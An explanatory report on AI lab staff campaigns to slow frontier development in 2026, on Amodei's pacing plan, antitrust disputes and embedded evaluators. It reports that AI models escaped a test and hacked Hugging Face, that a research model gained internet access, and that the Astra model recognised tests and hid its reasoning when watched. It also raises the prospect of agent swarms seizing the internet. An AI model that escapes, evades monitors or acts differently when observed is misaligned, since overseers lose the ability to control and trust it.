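The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That disclosure had already led employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to meet to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times.

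A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day has 1,134 names, including 62 from Meta. The table uses a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff totals come from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories, evening of 28 July | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
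| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, put it at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. That would mean a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, compared with 26,000 in the table. The share among researchers was probably higher than the table suggests, because LinkedIn's counts include salespeople and recruiters, though a few of them signed too.

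The many senior signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. Amodei was the only head of a major developer among the prominent names Mowshowitz lists. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only notable absence.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help build the tools. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately reply.

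Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three dismissed researchers, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July 2026 staff letter. About twice as many signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, when the company had fewer than a tenth as many staff. The 2023 signatories also threatened to resign en masse, while the 2026 signatories made no threats.

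### Why so many people could sign

Mowshowitz attributes the letter's support to its wording. People could agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one or sharing a particular view of how AI might cause a disaster, and "pacing" sounded less drastic than a pause or a shutdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for doing it. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he believed that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive.

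In Granovetter's terms, the narrow request lowered people's thresholds. An engineer who would call for a pause only after most of her colleagues had done so might sign this letter after only a handful had signed. The letter contained no demands of her employer, and she could hide her name, as 267 of the first 1,134 signatories did.

The number of signatures is also hard to interpret because signing was easy. It shows that many staff wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would accept a six-month delay at their own company.

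John Schulman of Thinking Machines valued the letter for creating common knowledge. An OpenAI researcher, for example, could now see that Meta's chief scientist was worried too. But the letter only made it common knowledge that senior people at rival companies thought they might need a way to coordinate. OpenAI still could not infer that Meta would slow down if OpenAI did. Anonymous signatures helped even less, since a rival can't tell whether they belong to chief engineers or recruiters. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

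### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He was at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026 and then moved to Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. On 8 September he said on X that he had resigned and that neither company was acting responsibly.

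In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Zarkesh made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

Coxon was still optimistic about coordination. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he argued that the Hugging Face incident had made a pacing agreement between American developers more feasible. He also urged researchers at those companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

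His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He revealed no secrets, and he rejects the label of whistleblower because he was only repeating in public what researchers say in private. Anthropic's staff saw it the same way, and one wrote in a message quoted by The Irish Times that "Jacob took the group chat public." Insiders therefore learned little new from the resignation, but they now knew that executives, politicians and the public had heard the same things.

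Others then spoke under their own names while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele at OpenAI wrote that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. All three had signed the July letter, as had Coxon, so his resignation probably did more to embolden people who were already worried than to change anyone's mind.

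Coxon's timing also mattered, because he resigned days after METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident, when the subject was already in the news. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August without causing a comparable stir, although he later posted a similar warning. Researchers at nonprofits that had long warned about AI quickly spread Coxon's posts, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times. Critics see a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The existing network explains how his message spread so fast, but it is not evidence that the network planned his resignation.

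The attention lasted for weeks. Senators as politically far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders responded within a day or so, and the speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

After Coxon resigned, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do. Some urged their executives to pause development. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

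By November the group was supporting interested employees and exploring ways to do more, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. Neither that essay nor The Irish Times gives the group's size or reports that it won any concessions from a company.

Astral Codex Ten argues for going further. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together, even without a recognised union, so a company may not dismiss them for organising or striking over workplace conditions. Some safety demands could count as workplace conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or adequate staffing of safety teams. Workers could also strike over other safety issues, but the company could then legally dismiss them.

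The essay relies less on the law than on how hard top researchers are to replace. It argues that if a dozen of them threatened to leave, their employer would want to negotiate. OpenAI's history only partly supports this. In 2023 the board gave in to nearly the whole staff, but in 2024 the company let its leading safety researchers leave and disbanded their team. The researchers who are hardest to replace may not be the ones who most want the company to slow down.

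A more promising idea is for workers at rival companies to coordinate. If OpenAI told its researchers to build a model that was harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do so first, the researchers could refuse and ask Anthropic's researchers to refuse as well. This would be a conditional pledge made by staff instead of companies. The essay adds that agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies.

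But to make such a pledge, researchers would have to tell each other what their employers were building, which is among the information companies guard most closely.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

The three people OpenAI dismissed on 1 October had been doing something similar, partly with the company's approval. Mikita Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans could not read. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which researchers read to catch misbehaviour. By 2026 some companies were exploring designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and coined the term "pacing", according to the three researchers'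 letter.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account published in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had helped METR with its investigation. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

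The researchers deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies being the source. The table gives the reasons they say they heard.

| Researcher | Reason, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
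| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from it first |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said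 the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that suspects a leak of its most valuable designs has good reason to worry about disappearing messages. But Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and the leak undermined the agreement on monitoring that the researchers were trying to arrange. OpenAI could also have given the researchers written reasons without making those reasons public. The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak of what he described as a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

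Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This matters for embedded evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that OpenAI can't repair the damage just by declaring its support for openness, because it would say that whether or not it was sincere. He thinks an early test of whether OpenAI means it would be setting clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, as the three researchers asked.

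California's SB 53 does not protect reports to outside groups such as METR and Redwood, but it could cover concerns that the researchers raised inside OpenAI. They would have to show that those concerns contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop outside evaluators, but so far it has not. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

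On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

### Whether staff moved the chief executives

The case that staff changed the executives' minds depends mostly on the order of events in September.

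| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Week before 28 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 28 July | Staff publish the letter, and Altman says on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its training for two weeks |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the incident |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| Same week | Staff urge executives to pause, and Altman tells an OpenAI staff meeting that the company would slow down alongside its rivals |
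| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower progress, and other chief executives soon agree |

The Wall Street Journal places the executives' endorsement of pacing after Coxon's resignation, but both Amodei and Altman had accepted the idea by 28 July. Amodei signed the letter, so it can hardly have persuaded him, and some Anthropic staff may have signed because he had. A day later, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

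In July they wanted to be able to slow down, but by 12 September they were saying that developers should. At the staff meeting, Altman said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards, according to two people who attended. The Irish Times does not give the day of the meeting, so Altman may have spoken before Coxon resigned.

The incident could explain most of this even if pressure from staff had no effect. It alarmed both employees and executives, who may have been reacting to it rather than to each other. Anthropic disclosed a similar incident about a week after OpenAI did, so both companies had direct evidence that they could not fully control their models.

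Events before the incident also support this explanation. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Staff then had the same access to executives and much the same message, but failed to persuade them.

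Executives also did not respond in proportion to the pressure from their own staff. Musk and Hassabis both quickly endorsed Amodei's call, although xAI had no prominent signatories and Google had a much smaller share of signatories than Anthropic. But Musk's support is weak evidence about what moved the others, because a developer that is behind may favor a general slowdown regardless of staff pressure.

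The companies faced other pressures, both to slow down and to keep going. Politicians were demanding action, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to do that may want to look responsible, but it also wants to show investors rapid growth. Executives also worried that an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law or let Chinese developers catch up.

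Staff probably had more effect on when and how strongly the executives spoke than on what they believed. Coxon made it awkward for the executives to stay silent, particularly Amodei, whose company presents itself as the careful one. Without the incident and METR's report, Coxon's warning might have attracted no more notice than Benton's departure. The executives' concession to their staff also required little of them at the time, since Altman offered to slow down only if his rivals did too.

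### Signing, resigning and organising

People who signed the July letter risked very little. More than a thousand others had signed, two of the companies had endorsed it, and signers could stay anonymous. Wang lost her job two months later, but neither she nor OpenAI has linked this to her signature.

Coxon gave up much more. He had been at Anthropic for only about two months, so he probably had few shares to lose, but he gave up the chance to earn more shortly before the company went public. He also became a target for people who want AI to advance faster. In exchange, he could speak freely, and Anthropic could no longer fire him for it. But he could use the threat of resigning only once, and he can no longer influence decisions from inside.

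Organising colleagues probably carries a larger expected financial loss than signing a letter, but a smaller one than resigning. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $4 million in shares if she resigned or was dismissed. If signing a letter carries a 0.1% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $4,000. If organising carries a 10% chance, it is $400,000, while resigning loses her the full $4 million. The percentages are guesses. An organiser can also lose the money without having chosen to leave, and she faces the risk again each time she contacts someone at another company.

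The risk to each person should fall as more people join, because a company can replace three researchers more easily than three hundred. The first organisers are therefore the most exposed, although everyone who wants a slower race would benefit from their work. People who have already left can do some of the organising without fear of dismissal, as Mishkin did when she announced the Coalition. But they cannot withhold their labour, so they still need current employees who are willing to withhold theirs.

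## The September 2026 call to slow down and the antitrust lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind all said that AI development should slow down. Six days later, four of their customers sued the companies over those statements. By December, Anthropic had let outside evaluators into its offices and postponed training its next model, but there was little sign that the industry as a whole had slowed.

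### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and since the summer it had been advancing much faster. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast.

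Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
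2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed at once to the first step, the only one that needs no agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight says the second could limit the computing power used for training, the kind of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei ranks four possible agreements for the third step, from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause.

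The other three leaders endorsed less than the headlines suggested. The table draws on Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

| | Endorsed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | The need to pace, and embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Federal safety rules would be welcome, but developers need not wait for them |
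| Musk | "Dario is right" | Research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public |
| Hassabis | The direction of the essay | The details "need working through" |

Musk's version is much weaker than Amodei's, because a developer can still use a model that is closed to the public to help build the next one. In Altman's version, the slowdown is a side effect of doing safety work properly. He expected progress to remain rapid but to be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. Amodei's second step would instead limit progress directly.

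### Checking on a rival

A developer will hesitate to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Arms-control treaties avoided this problem by limiting only what each side could observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which nobody could detect from a distance, and that a later treaty capped missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

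An evaluator inside the company can tell the difference, so Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. These evaluators would also shorten the time a firm can race in secret, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The two-firm stag hunt shows how accurate evaluators have to be to change a rival's decision. In that game, a firm is careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Suppose Firm A thinks there is a 60% chance that Firm B is careful, so it plans to go fast. Evaluators inside Firm B then publish a clean report. They always clear a careful firm, but they also wrongly clear 40% of fast ones. The report raises A's estimate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 79%, so A decides to be careful. If the evaluators wrongly cleared 80% of fast firms, A's estimate would rise only to 65%, and A would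 still go fast.

Each developer also needs evaluators at its rivals, because METR's staff at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic but cannot tell Anthropic about OpenAI. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

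### How the plan differs from coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already proposed a more specific scheme, whose five steps overlap with Amodei's first two.

| Coordinated pausing | Amodei's September plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities | Embedded evaluators examine training and safety practices as well as finished models |
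| 2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development | A model with a given capability might have to pass safety checks before its developer could continue |
| 3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work | Developers agree on general limits to the pace of progress in advance |
| 4. Developers analyse the danger and add safeguards | Developers use the extra time for safety research and testing |
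| 5. Developers resume only when they meet safety thresholds | Evaluators confirm that developers have taken adequate time |

The biggest difference is in the third row. Suppose a three-month pause costs a developer $200 million in delayed sales and $300 million because customers move to rivals that don't pause. If the rivals have to pause too, the developer loses only the $200 million, so it has less reason to hide a failed test. In return, each developer has to stop work over dangers found at the others. Amodei's general limits would also keep rivals at the same pace, but developers would have to agree on that pace before anyone had found a specific danger.

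Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run their scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire a single auditor whose findings bind them all, or obey a law. METR, which has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, could perhaps become that auditor. It would have to tell one company that another's model was dangerous without revealing how the model worked. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR already keeps its embedded team's work on Anthropic secret from its other researchers.

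Alaga and Schuett also warned that coordinated pausing might break antitrust law. Amodei's second step has the same problem.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did any good.

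A joint slowdown closely resembles a limit on output. If four carmakers agreed to bring out new models every six years instead of every three, their customers would get worse cars than competition would have given them. An agreement among AI developers to postpone better models would affect their customers in a similar way. Holland & Knight think that if a court saw restricting production as an agreement's sole purpose, no safety argument would be likely to save it.

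The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden engineers to compete on price, claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's case for pacing is close to that argument, since he blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. Even under the rule of reason, developers would do better to argue that pacing improves competition, for example by giving customers products they can trust.

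Joint safety research carries less antitrust risk because it produces something new and leaves each company free to decide when to release its models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can spare companies triple damages if they notify the government. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the Act's protection only partial.

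Joint safety research can be hard to distinguish from restraint of competition. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor can release a model. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on which collaborations were safe under antitrust law, and it had not replaced them by July 2026.

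### Four subscribers sue

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make AI subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the coordination took place largely on 12 September, though Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace its start to the July staff letter.

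The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs object that the companies took a "shortcut" by restraining themselves collectively, when each should be accountable for its own products. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

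The suit has two weaknesses. First, courts do not infer an agreement just because rivals copy each other, and public posts by four executives, one of whom endorsed only a direction, are weak evidence of one. Private conversations may be more useful to the plaintiffs. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But those talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing down. Second, the plaintiffs have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult if the models keep improving.

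The plaintiffs filed the suit as a proposed class action, so a judge still had to decide whether they could represent other subscribers. Even a weak suit may make company lawyers cautious, because the damages could be large. If 10 million people paid $20 a month and a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less, together they would lose $120 million a year. A court would triple that to $360 million.

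### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei foresaw the legal problem. He asked the government to mediate between developers, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and Lehane said the current talks did not need one.

The White House was unsympathetic. President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". David Sacks, who chairs his council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down on their own. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, that customers and liability law already gave them reason to be careful, and that they should stop pretending they needed a waiver to "form a cartel".

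Sacks's dare does not address the collective action problem between the two companies. He also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Section 1 might forbid such an agreement, and a presidential adviser's approval would not stop a customer from suing.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former antitrust officials, most of whom doubted that developers needed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

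Some of this disagreement disappears once one asks what the developers want to agree on.

| Form of cooperation | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer slows down by itself, without an understanding with the others | Very low |
| Developers share technical information about threats and weaknesses | Low: regulators approved similar sharing on cybersecurity in 2014 |
| Developers pay for safety research together | Fairly low: the rule of reason probably applies |
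| Developers set common safety thresholds for releases | Uncertain |
| Developers limit computing power, capabilities or release dates | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Lehane and Kanter mainly discussed the kinds of cooperation in the second and third rows. Amodei's limits on pace belong in the last row, and his request for legal protection is much easier to defend there. Favorable guidance from regulators might not be enough, because it would not bind private plaintiffs.

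Congress was considering a narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, it would protect warnings between developers but not an agreement to slow down. Amodei's broader request met resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

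A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace them. He also wanted voluntary coordination, because AI was advancing quickly and passing laws takes time.

### Self-interest and private rules

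Many critics suspected that the plan served Anthropic's own interests. Il Foglio described a familiar way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company adopts an expensive practice and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it, as Baptists and bootleggers did with limits on alcohol sales. Il Foglio argues that Amodei is playing both parts. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* likewise predicts that strict rules will stifle new companies that cannot afford to comply. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

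The cost argument has some force. A team of evaluators costing $50 million a year would take up 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 25% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. However, Amodei's rules target frontier developers, and few companies with budgets that small train frontier models. A speed limit could also hurt the leader, because companies behind it could catch up while it waited.

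Amodei's later proposals are also evidence against the idea that he only wants protection. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas and that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from liability. A company seeking a monopoly would probably ask for the opposite.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he complains about. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, whatever its leaders believe. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar objection: if AI is as important as Amodei says, a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write its rules behind an antitrust waiver. This objection is harder to answer than the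 charge of greed, because private rules could neglect everyone else's interests even if the people writing them meant well.

Legislation is the natural response, and Amodei wants it too, but it shifts the problem to government officials. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

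Sacks proposed judging the companies by whether they slowed down without a waiver. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was a bid to capture the regulators. But in a stag hunt, even a sincere developer would keep going until it trusted its rivals to stop, so carrying on is weak evidence of bad faith. Making a sacrifice alone, though, would be good evidence of sincerity.

### Evaluators arrive at Anthropic

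Anthropic kept part of its promise on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes these terms.

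Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, so publicity may have helped METR get better terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

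The choice of evaluators is also disputed. Anthropic is paying Faculty, which the consulting company Accenture owns, to test its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking for evaluators that AI companies don't own, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

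METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics point to personal connections. The American Conservative notes that Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, co-founded Open Philanthropy, which the magazine says partly funds METR. However, METR publicly said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's AI progress was accelerating, which is some evidence of METR's independence.

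The small number of evaluators may be a bigger problem than their loyalties. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with a frontier developer's internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

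### Pauses at OpenAI, and two accords

OpenAI accepted evaluators more slowly, starting with the October pilot, but it twice stopped work on its own. It paused partially in August, and from 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

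Both pauses delayed OpenAI, but they followed failures of its own security. They show that the company will stop when it loses control of a model, which is different from slowing down so that safety research can keep up. The pauses were also not coordinated with other developers. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, other developers would have paused related work when they learned of the problem, but they had no obligation to do so in September.

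OpenAI was less cautious about releasing Astra. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Developers also signed two joint pledges that autumn. The details of the Paris Call come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

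| | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with President Trump | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Did not sign | Microsoft, whose chief executive attended | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
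| Main promises | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator, and oversight by a board committee | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Missing | Legal force, a common auditor and a common test method | Deadlines and common limits on risk |

Under the White House Accord, Meta and Nvidia also agreed to work with outside evaluators, a part of Amodei's first step that they had not previously promised. But each company can use a different evaluator and different tests, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start".

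The signatories of the White House Accord also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were separately hoping to set up a standards body, according to Diena.lt. Common tests would help outsiders compare the companies and would carry less antitrust risk than limits on speed. But neither accord requires anyone to develop AI more slowly.

### Amodei's November proposals

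On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed five elements for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes them:

- Developers would assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
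- A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The last proposal resembles the final step of coordinated pausing, in which developers resume work only when they meet safety thresholds. Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that risk reports and tests would have enough force. A developer could meet the law's literal requirements with one document and keep its real policy in another. He thinks Anthropic has already done this under California's SB 53.

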